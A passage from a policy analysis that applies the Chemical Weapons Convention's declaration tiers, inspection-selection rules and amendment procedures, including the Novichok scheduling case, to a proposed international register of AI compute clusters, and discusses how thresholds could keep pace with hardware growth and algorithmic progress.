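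An older dataset gives a similar order of magnitude. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system needed at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance at the time, which meant about 2,000 H100s in March 2025 but fewer than 40 in 2019. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Scaling up 500 systems in proportion gives 2,500 to 5,000, though many of the older systems would now be too small for Tier 3.

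The share of total capacity that a dataset covers is also a poor guide to the share of systems it covers. Pilz and colleagues found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, but a much smaller share of total capacity. The systems they missed were therefore probably smaller on average, and more numerous than scaling up the count by capacity would suggest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of at most 15 for its draft rule is compatible with these numbers because the bureau counted companies, and a few companies own most of the large sites. Eight named owners held 23 of the 24 largest sites on Epoch AI's June list, and Google alone held seven.

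These datasets all track AI hardware, so they don't show how many sites the catch-all tier would add. At a threshold of 10 megawatts, the tier would include many ordinary cloud data centres, so its declaration would have to be very short.

### Sites near a threshold

Outside estimates are often too rough to put a site in the right tier. Epoch AI reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Ten of the 39 sites on the June list are within a factor of 1.4 of 100,000 H100-equivalents, five above and five below. Estimates of computing capacity are even less certain than power estimates because they also depend on which chips the site uses.

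Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in northern China shows how large the error can be. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in June and 32,000 in September. The later estimate assumes about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips, each with roughly 15 per cent of an H100's speed. The site would be in Tier 1 by number of chips but in Tier 2 by computing capacity. Its operator could work out the capacity from an equipment list, which is a good reason to ask for declarations instead of relying on satellites.

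A power threshold can only roughly match a threshold in H100-equivalents, because compute per megawatt varies widely between sites. Zhangbei has about 190 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Colossus 2 has about 1,180. At those ratios, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power could hold between about 1,900 and 11,800 H100-equivalents.

### The paperwork

A register of 1,500 AI sites would be less than a third the size of the OPCW's. The burden on companies depends more on how much information each declaration requires. The American draft rule would have taken 15 companies an estimated 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. If every site in Tiers 1 and 2 took that long, the total would be about 100,000 hours a year.

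The real figure would probably be lower, because a company with several sites would use the same staff and records for all of them. For the 1,200 sites in Tier 3, the form should need only an address, an owner, an operator and a count of each type of chip. If each site took two hours, which is an invented figure, Tier 3 would add 2,400 hours.

### What counts as one site

The number of sites depends on how the register draws their boundaries. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings don't have to be connected by a network. Pilz and colleagues required a contiguous campus.

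Analysts who define a site differently get different counts. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis groups Google's campuses at Omaha and nearby Council Bluffs into one cluster. Epoch AI lists them separately, with about 140,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents in June. The register would have two Tier 1 sites under Epoch AI's definition and one site of about 300,000 under SemiAnalysis'. Google's site at Papillion, just outside Omaha, had 80,000. It would be in Tier 2 by itself but in Tier 1 if the register grouped it with its neighbours.

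Distance is a sensible test for inspections because a team can only visit one place at a time. A company can check a 10-kilometre rule on a map, and changes to network cabling don't affect the result. The rule should add up the compute of every company in a building. If two companies each keep 60,000 H100-equivalents in the same building, the site belongs in Tier 1, and only the building's operator is sure to know the total.

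A distance rule misses capacity that one owner has spread over a wide area. Suppose a company has twelve sites in different cities, each with 900 H100-equivalents. None of them has to register, although together they hold 10,800, enough for Tier 2. Pilz and colleagues expect that limits on electrical power may lead companies to spread training runs over several locations, so dispersed capacity could become more useful.

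The register could therefore add an owner test. Once an owner's total in a country reached 10,000 H100-equivalents, that country's government would declare all the owner's sites above some low size, such as 100, and report their combined use. The test should treat companies under common control as one owner, as the US Senate's electricity bill does. Splitting a cluster among more buildings or subsidiaries would then gain the company nothing, because the total would stay the same.

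Splitting between unrelated owners is harder to deal with, but knowing who uses the chips helps. On Epoch AI's June list, Anthropic was the only named user of three Amazon sites and Colossus 1, which together had about 1.35 million H100-equivalents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owned any of the sites on the list, so a register of owners alone would leave out two of the leading AI developers.

Declarations for Tiers 1 and 2 should therefore name any tenant with more than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site. Tenants who rent smaller amounts from many owners would have to report their own total. The Secretariat could then add up each tenant's capacity across owners, but it would have to keep these totals separate from the site totals to avoid counting chips twice. Outsiders can't reliably calculate tenants' totals because they aren't always sure who uses a site. Globaia's *The Build-out*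 explains that Epoch AI's data label each user as confident, likely or speculative.

Operators could still split their compute across borders. Each government would see only the part on its own territory, so only an international secretariat could compare the declarations.

### The OPCW's geographical rule applied to compute

AI compute is unevenly spread among countries. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States has about 75 per cent of the performance and China has 15 per cent. China's share is uncertain because its sites are hard to verify from public sources. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September data were Chinese.

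Imagine a register with 700 inspectable sites, 600 of them in one large country and five in each of twenty small countries. Under the OPCW's rule, each country earns 1 + ½√n geographical points for its n sites:

- large country: 1 + ½√600 = 13.2 points
- each small country: 1 + ½√5 = 2.12 points
- all twenty small countries: 42.4 points

The large country has 86 per cent of the sites but about 24 per cent of the geographical weight (13.2 of the 55.6 points). With 100 inspections a year and no other weighting, it would receive about 24. The twenty small countries would receive the other 76, nearly four each. On average, inspectors would return to a site in a small country every 16 months and to a site in the large country every 25 years.

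The OPCW's formula also has a technical half, based on risk scores, but it would do little to correct this if every site had the same score. If each scored 10, the large country's chance of being drawn next would rise only from 24 to 27 per cent, because the technical half also uses a square root. If the large country's sites scored 100 and the others 10, its chance would be about 41 per cent.

The national caps would cause a further problem. The Convention limits a country with five Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to three inspections a year in those tiers, and any country to 20. If the compute register copied these caps, the small countries could receive at most 60 inspections and the large country 20, so the inspectorate could make only 80 of the 100 visits it had money for.

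### Capacity, risk or full coverage

The register could choose which sites to visit by capacity or by risk score, or it could visit every site in the top tier. To compare these methods, suppose that 60 of the 700 sites are in Tier 1, with 300,000 H100-equivalents each, and the other 640 are in Tier 2, with 20,000 each. The large country has 50 of the Tier 1 sites, and ten of the small countries have one each.

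Suppose also that 100 sites are high-risk because they have a very large single network and have recently trained a large model. Of these, 40 are in Tier 1 and 60 in Tier 2, in the same proportions in every country. Each high-risk site has a risk score of 10, and every other site has a score of 1. The table shows the expected results of 100 inspections a year without national caps.

| Method | Visits to Tier 1 sites | Visits to high-risk sites | Visits in the large country |
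|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted draw | 9 | 14 | 86 |
| OPCW geographical points only | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| Draw in proportion to capacity | 58 | 43 | 84 |
| Draw in proportion to risk score | 26 | 63 | 85 |
| All of Tier 1, the rest by geographical points | 60 | 44 | 59 |
| All of Tier 1, the rest by risk score | 60 | 60 | 84 |

The geographical rule does no better than an unweighted draw at reaching large or high-risk sites. It only moves the visits to other countries.

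Selecting sites by capacity covers most of Tier 1 and requires only a count of chips, with no judgement about risk. It is weaker in Tier 2, where each site has about a 6 per cent chance of a visit in a year, so an operator with something to hide would do better to use several sites of 20,000 chips than one of 300,000.

Drawing by risk score reaches the most high-risk sites in the example, but that result depends on the assumption that every declaration is correct. Suppose that operators of half the high-risk sites, in both tiers, give false answers and receive a score of 1. A draw by risk score would then reach about four of those 50 sites in a year. Visiting all of Tier 1 and drawing the rest by score would reach about 21, because 20 of the 50 are in Tier 1 and would be visited whatever their score.

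Inspecting every site in the top tier therefore looks like the best starting point. Its 60 sites are few enough to visit every year, unlike the thousands of OCPFs. Nobody could accuse the Secretariat of choosing targets for political reasons, because the rule would apply to any country that built a cluster of that size. The remaining visits could follow a mix of risk and geography, depending on how much weight member states gave to spreading the burden.

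This method would not work under the OPCW's limit of 20, since the large country has 50 sites in Tier 1 alone. The Convention doesn't apply that limit to Schedule 1 and 2 facilities, and a compute register could likewise exempt its top tier. The large country might well object, as it would receive at least 50 inspections a year while half the small countries had no guaranteed visits. The fifth method in the table might ease that objection somewhat, since it gives the large country 59 per cent of the visits for 86 per cent of the sites.

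The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. If a Tier 1 visit took 18 inspector-days, like a Schedule 2 inspection, and other visits took eight, like an OCPF inspection, 100 visits would take 1,400 inspector-days. The OPCW used about 2,200 on industry inspections in 2024. Compute inspections might take longer, at least in the first years, because nobody has experience with them.

Inspectors could sample racks instead of counting all 300,000 chips. If 5 per cent of a site's racks held undeclared chips, a random sample of 59 racks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those racks, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The required sample is almost the same for a site with 1,000 racks as for one with 10,000. If only 1 per cent of the racks held undeclared chips, inspectors would need to open about 300 for the same chance of finding one. The method works only if inspectors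 can choose the racks and see every room, so an operator could defeat it by keeping one hall closed, citing commercial secrecy.

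## Revising lists and thresholds as technology changes

The Convention opened for signature in 1993, and its lists and tonnages reflect the chemistry of that time. Its members have since expanded Schedule 1 once and apparently have not changed any tonnage threshold. Compute thresholds would need revising far more often because AI hardware and the methods for using it improve every year.

### Two ways to change the treaty

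The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* contains a slow procedure for amending the treaty and a quicker one for changing its annexes. An amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of States Parties ask for it. A majority of all States Parties must vote for the amendment, with none against, and every country that voted for it must then ratify it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that any country can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and never ratifying it.

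The quicker procedure is for administrative or technical changes to the annexes. All changes to the schedules must go through it, but it can't alter the rules for challenge inspections. It works as follows:

- A State Party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
- The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
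- States Parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
- If any State Party objects, the next Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.
- An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies governments. It binds every State Party, including any that voted against it.

A country may object to the merits of a change or argue that the change isn't technical. A single country can delay a change but can't block it alone. Without an objection, the procedure takes about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180).

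Changing a tonnage threshold is less straightforward than changing a schedule. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) notes that BZ has special thresholds, but the figures are in the Verification Annex. A change to that annex qualifies for the quicker procedure only if it is administrative or technical, and a country that expected more inspections could call the change political. The drafters of a compute register could avoid this dispute by stating in the treaty that threshold changes count as technical.

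### The Novichok amendment

In March 2018 an attacker in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union reportedly developed. A second incident, in Amesbury, killed Dawn Sturgess. The agent was not on any of the Convention's schedules. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had considered these agents in 2011 but had no information it could verify.

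In April 2018 Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change to the schedules, but only a State Party can formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one in October.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three countries submit a joint proposal | – |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 85 |
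| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 232 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies governments | 13 |
| 7 June 2020 | Change enters into force | 180 |

The process took 600 days, about eight months longer than the standard 360. Russia's objection caused most of the delay because the Conference did not meet until November.

Russia had also submitted a rival package of five proposals. The Council voted against it in February 2019, mainly because the Secretariat found that one of the five, a group of 14 chemicals, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Russian Federation (2019) argued that the procedure requires the Council to formally recommend rejection and that it had never done so. Burundi then objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the Conference.

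The two sides disagreed about how widely to define the new entries. The joint proposal covered two families of chemicals, in which the carbon chains attached to a common core could vary in length and shape. Kelle shows how large such a family can be. There are 879 possible chains with one to ten carbon atoms, leaving out rings. Two positions can each hold any of these or a hydrogen atom, giving 880 options each. Another position holds a pair of chains whose order doesn't matter, giving 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 options. The total is

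880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11 structures.

Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia considered the joint proposal scientifically substandard and one of its chemicals "theoretical". Critics also pointed out that some chemicals in the proposed families might not be very toxic. Russia's two overlapping entries covered only seven structures, and Stewart (2019), a British diplomat at the OPCW, warned that such narrow definitions could create loopholes.

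A wide definition seems better for a list that takes 20 months to change, because it covers variants that nobody has made yet. The same applies to AI chips. If a register listed chips by model, each new model would be exempt until governments added it. A formula such as total processing performance covers new models from the day they go on sale.

Russia eventually dropped the 14 chemicals, and the Conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package by consensus. According to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), no country had to ratify the changes. National records don't always match the treaty's timetable. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada, one of the countries that had proposed it.

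Declarations took longer still. The treaty has no specific rules for declaring facilities that already handle a newly listed chemical, so the Secretariat had to work out a deadline from the existing ones. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set the deadline at 2 October 2020, 31 months after the Salisbury attack, for facilities that planned to keep handling such a chemical in 2021.

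The list was already incomplete by then. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok, which combined features of two of the new entries but fitted neither. Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals can be complete.

Using Novichoks was illegal even before the amendment added them to Schedule 1, because the treaty's ban doesn't depend on the schedules. The amendment's legal effect was to subject them to Schedule 1 declarations, inspections and other controls, although Global Affairs Canada's *Canada alarmed by Russia's objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) described the dispute as one about whether to ban them. A compute register with no ban behind it would lack this protection, so a cluster that fell below outdated thresholds would have no obligations.

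### Why the tonnages have lasted

British guidance from 2025 still uses the treaty's original thresholds, such as 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. The Conference did set concentration limits for mixtures in 2000 and 2009, but the treaty had left those limits for the Conference to decide.

A tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1993, so a threshold set in tonnes goes out of date slowly in that respect. Production equipment has changed more. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) notes that 3D printers can make parts for chemical reactors from materials including metals and chemically resistant polymers, and that the printers are becoming cheaper and easier to use. In 2025 the head of the Board's working group on AI told members that language models can generate synthesis routes, which automated equipment can then carry out without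 human intervention.

These developments make small plants more useful to a weapons programme, but tonnage thresholds leave them out. A compact reactor making 3 kilograms of an unlisted phosphorus compound an hour, for 8,000 hours a year, would produce 24 tonnes, which is below the 30-tonne PSF threshold. If the site made little else, its government would not have to declare it. Lowering the threshold to 10 tonnes would bring in this plant, along with many harmless ones. Adding a question about equipment to the declaration form would not identify the plant, because the site would not have to fill in the form.

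OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) recommends considering a workshop on chemical agents and their precursors before the next Review Conference. The workshop would provide a scientific basis for "ongoing discussions" about the schedules and related matters such as declaration thresholds. The Board has not proposed new figures, but the discussions suggest that at least some governments regard the thresholds as open to change more than 30 years after negotiators chose them.

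### Growth in hardware

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The time a cluster class takes to grow tenfold at that rate is

t = ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years.

If the typical new cluster has a tenth of the capacity that triggers a duty, its successors will reach the threshold in about two and a half years.

Growth may have been faster since then. The leading system had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in March 2025, and Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 roughly 18 months later. That is 7.4 times as many, or growth of about 3.8 times a year. The comparison is rough because it uses only two sites, taken from datasets that define a site differently. Epoch AI's figures for the world's total stock of AI chips in 2026 suggest growth of two to three times a year.

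| | At 2.5 times a year | At 3.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during a revision without objections (about a year) | 2.5 times | 3.8 times |
| Growth during a revision as long as the Novichok one (20 months) | 4.6 times | 9 times |
| Growth in five years, the usual gap between Review Conferences | 98 times | about 800 times |
| Time to grow tenfold | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

In the four-tier example, each tier for AI sites starts at ten times the capacity of the tier below. At the faster rate, clusters would grow by almost a whole tier in the time governments took to agree on one revision.

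Fixed thresholds would then include too many sites. If every site in the example grew tenfold, the 240 in Tier 2 would join the 60 in Tier 1. Visiting all 300 every year, at 18 inspector-days each, would raise the total from 1,080 inspector-days to 5,400, more than twice what the OPCW used for all its industry inspections in 2024.

### Growth in what the hardware can do

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make small clusters more capable. A cluster just below 1,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest AI threshold in the example, would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, matching the resulting model two years later would take a ninth of the compute. The same cluster could then do the work in less than 11 months and would still be below the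 registration threshold.

Hardware growth is a reason to raise a threshold, and algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. The next table adjusts a starting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents for each factor separately.

| Years from now | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest clusters | Threshold that tracks a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 3,300 |
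| 2 | 62,500 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 156,000 | 370 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 400. Governments would have to decide what the threshold is for, because an average of the two would serve neither purpose. If they want to monitor the developers of the most advanced models, they should raise it as clusters grow. If they are worried about a particular model ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, they should lower it, because the danger doesn't shrink when other clusters get bigger.

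### Ways to keep thresholds current

Scheduled reviews are the most familiar remedy. The Convention's five-year review interval would be far too long for compute, but its Conference meets every year, and a compute treaty could put thresholds on each year's agenda. Members might still meet and decide nothing, as happened with OCPF selection at the 2008 Review Conference, so annual reviews would need a default rule for such cases.

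Governments could instead delegate the decision. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10^25 FLOP threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block the change. A compute treaty could similarly let its secretariat move a threshold by up to a factor of three each year unless two-thirds of members objected. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single objection sends a change to the Conference.

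States may refuse to give officials this much power, since a new threshold would change which countries receive inspections. India already insists on consensus before the OPCW changes how it selects Schedule 2 sites. Officials might also leave a threshold alone to avoid an argument, or raise it under pressure from industry.

An indexed threshold would adjust without a yearly decision. The treaty could set it at, say, 5 per cent of the average capacity of the ten largest declared sites. Pilz and colleagues used a simpler index for their dataset, a cut-off at 1 per cent of the leading system's capacity. That cut-off would rise from about 2,000 H100s in March 2025 to nearly 15,000 if Colossus 2 were the leading system.

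An index fails to account for better algorithms. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could drop off the register while keeping all its chips, even as better algorithms made it more capable. A few companies could also raise the threshold for everyone else by building enormous clusters. Averaging ten sites limits the influence of any one site, but a single company can own several large sites, as Google does.

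A sunset clause would make a threshold expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. This would force them to review it, but opponents of the register could end it by refusing to renew the threshold. It would be safer for a stricter threshold to replace the old one if governments did not renew it. Countries with many clusters would then have a reason to negotiate, though they might refuse to join a treaty with such a clause.

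It may be best to revise the declaration and inspection thresholds differently. Declarations take little effort, so the declaration threshold could stay at 1,000 H100-equivalents, with a yearly review of whether to lower it. If every site grew tenfold and the pattern in the example continued at smaller sizes, the number of registered AI sites would rise from 1,500 to about 7,500. That is more than the OPCW's 5,500 facilities, but a short form would keep the work manageable.

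Inspections are expensive, so the top tier could consist of the 60 largest sites, whatever their capacity. The number of guaranteed visits would then stay the same as clusters grew. The secretariat could publish the new capacity cut-off each year after receiving the declarations. Sites that dropped out of the top 60 would enter the weighted draw, where recently training a large model would still raise a site's chance of a visit.
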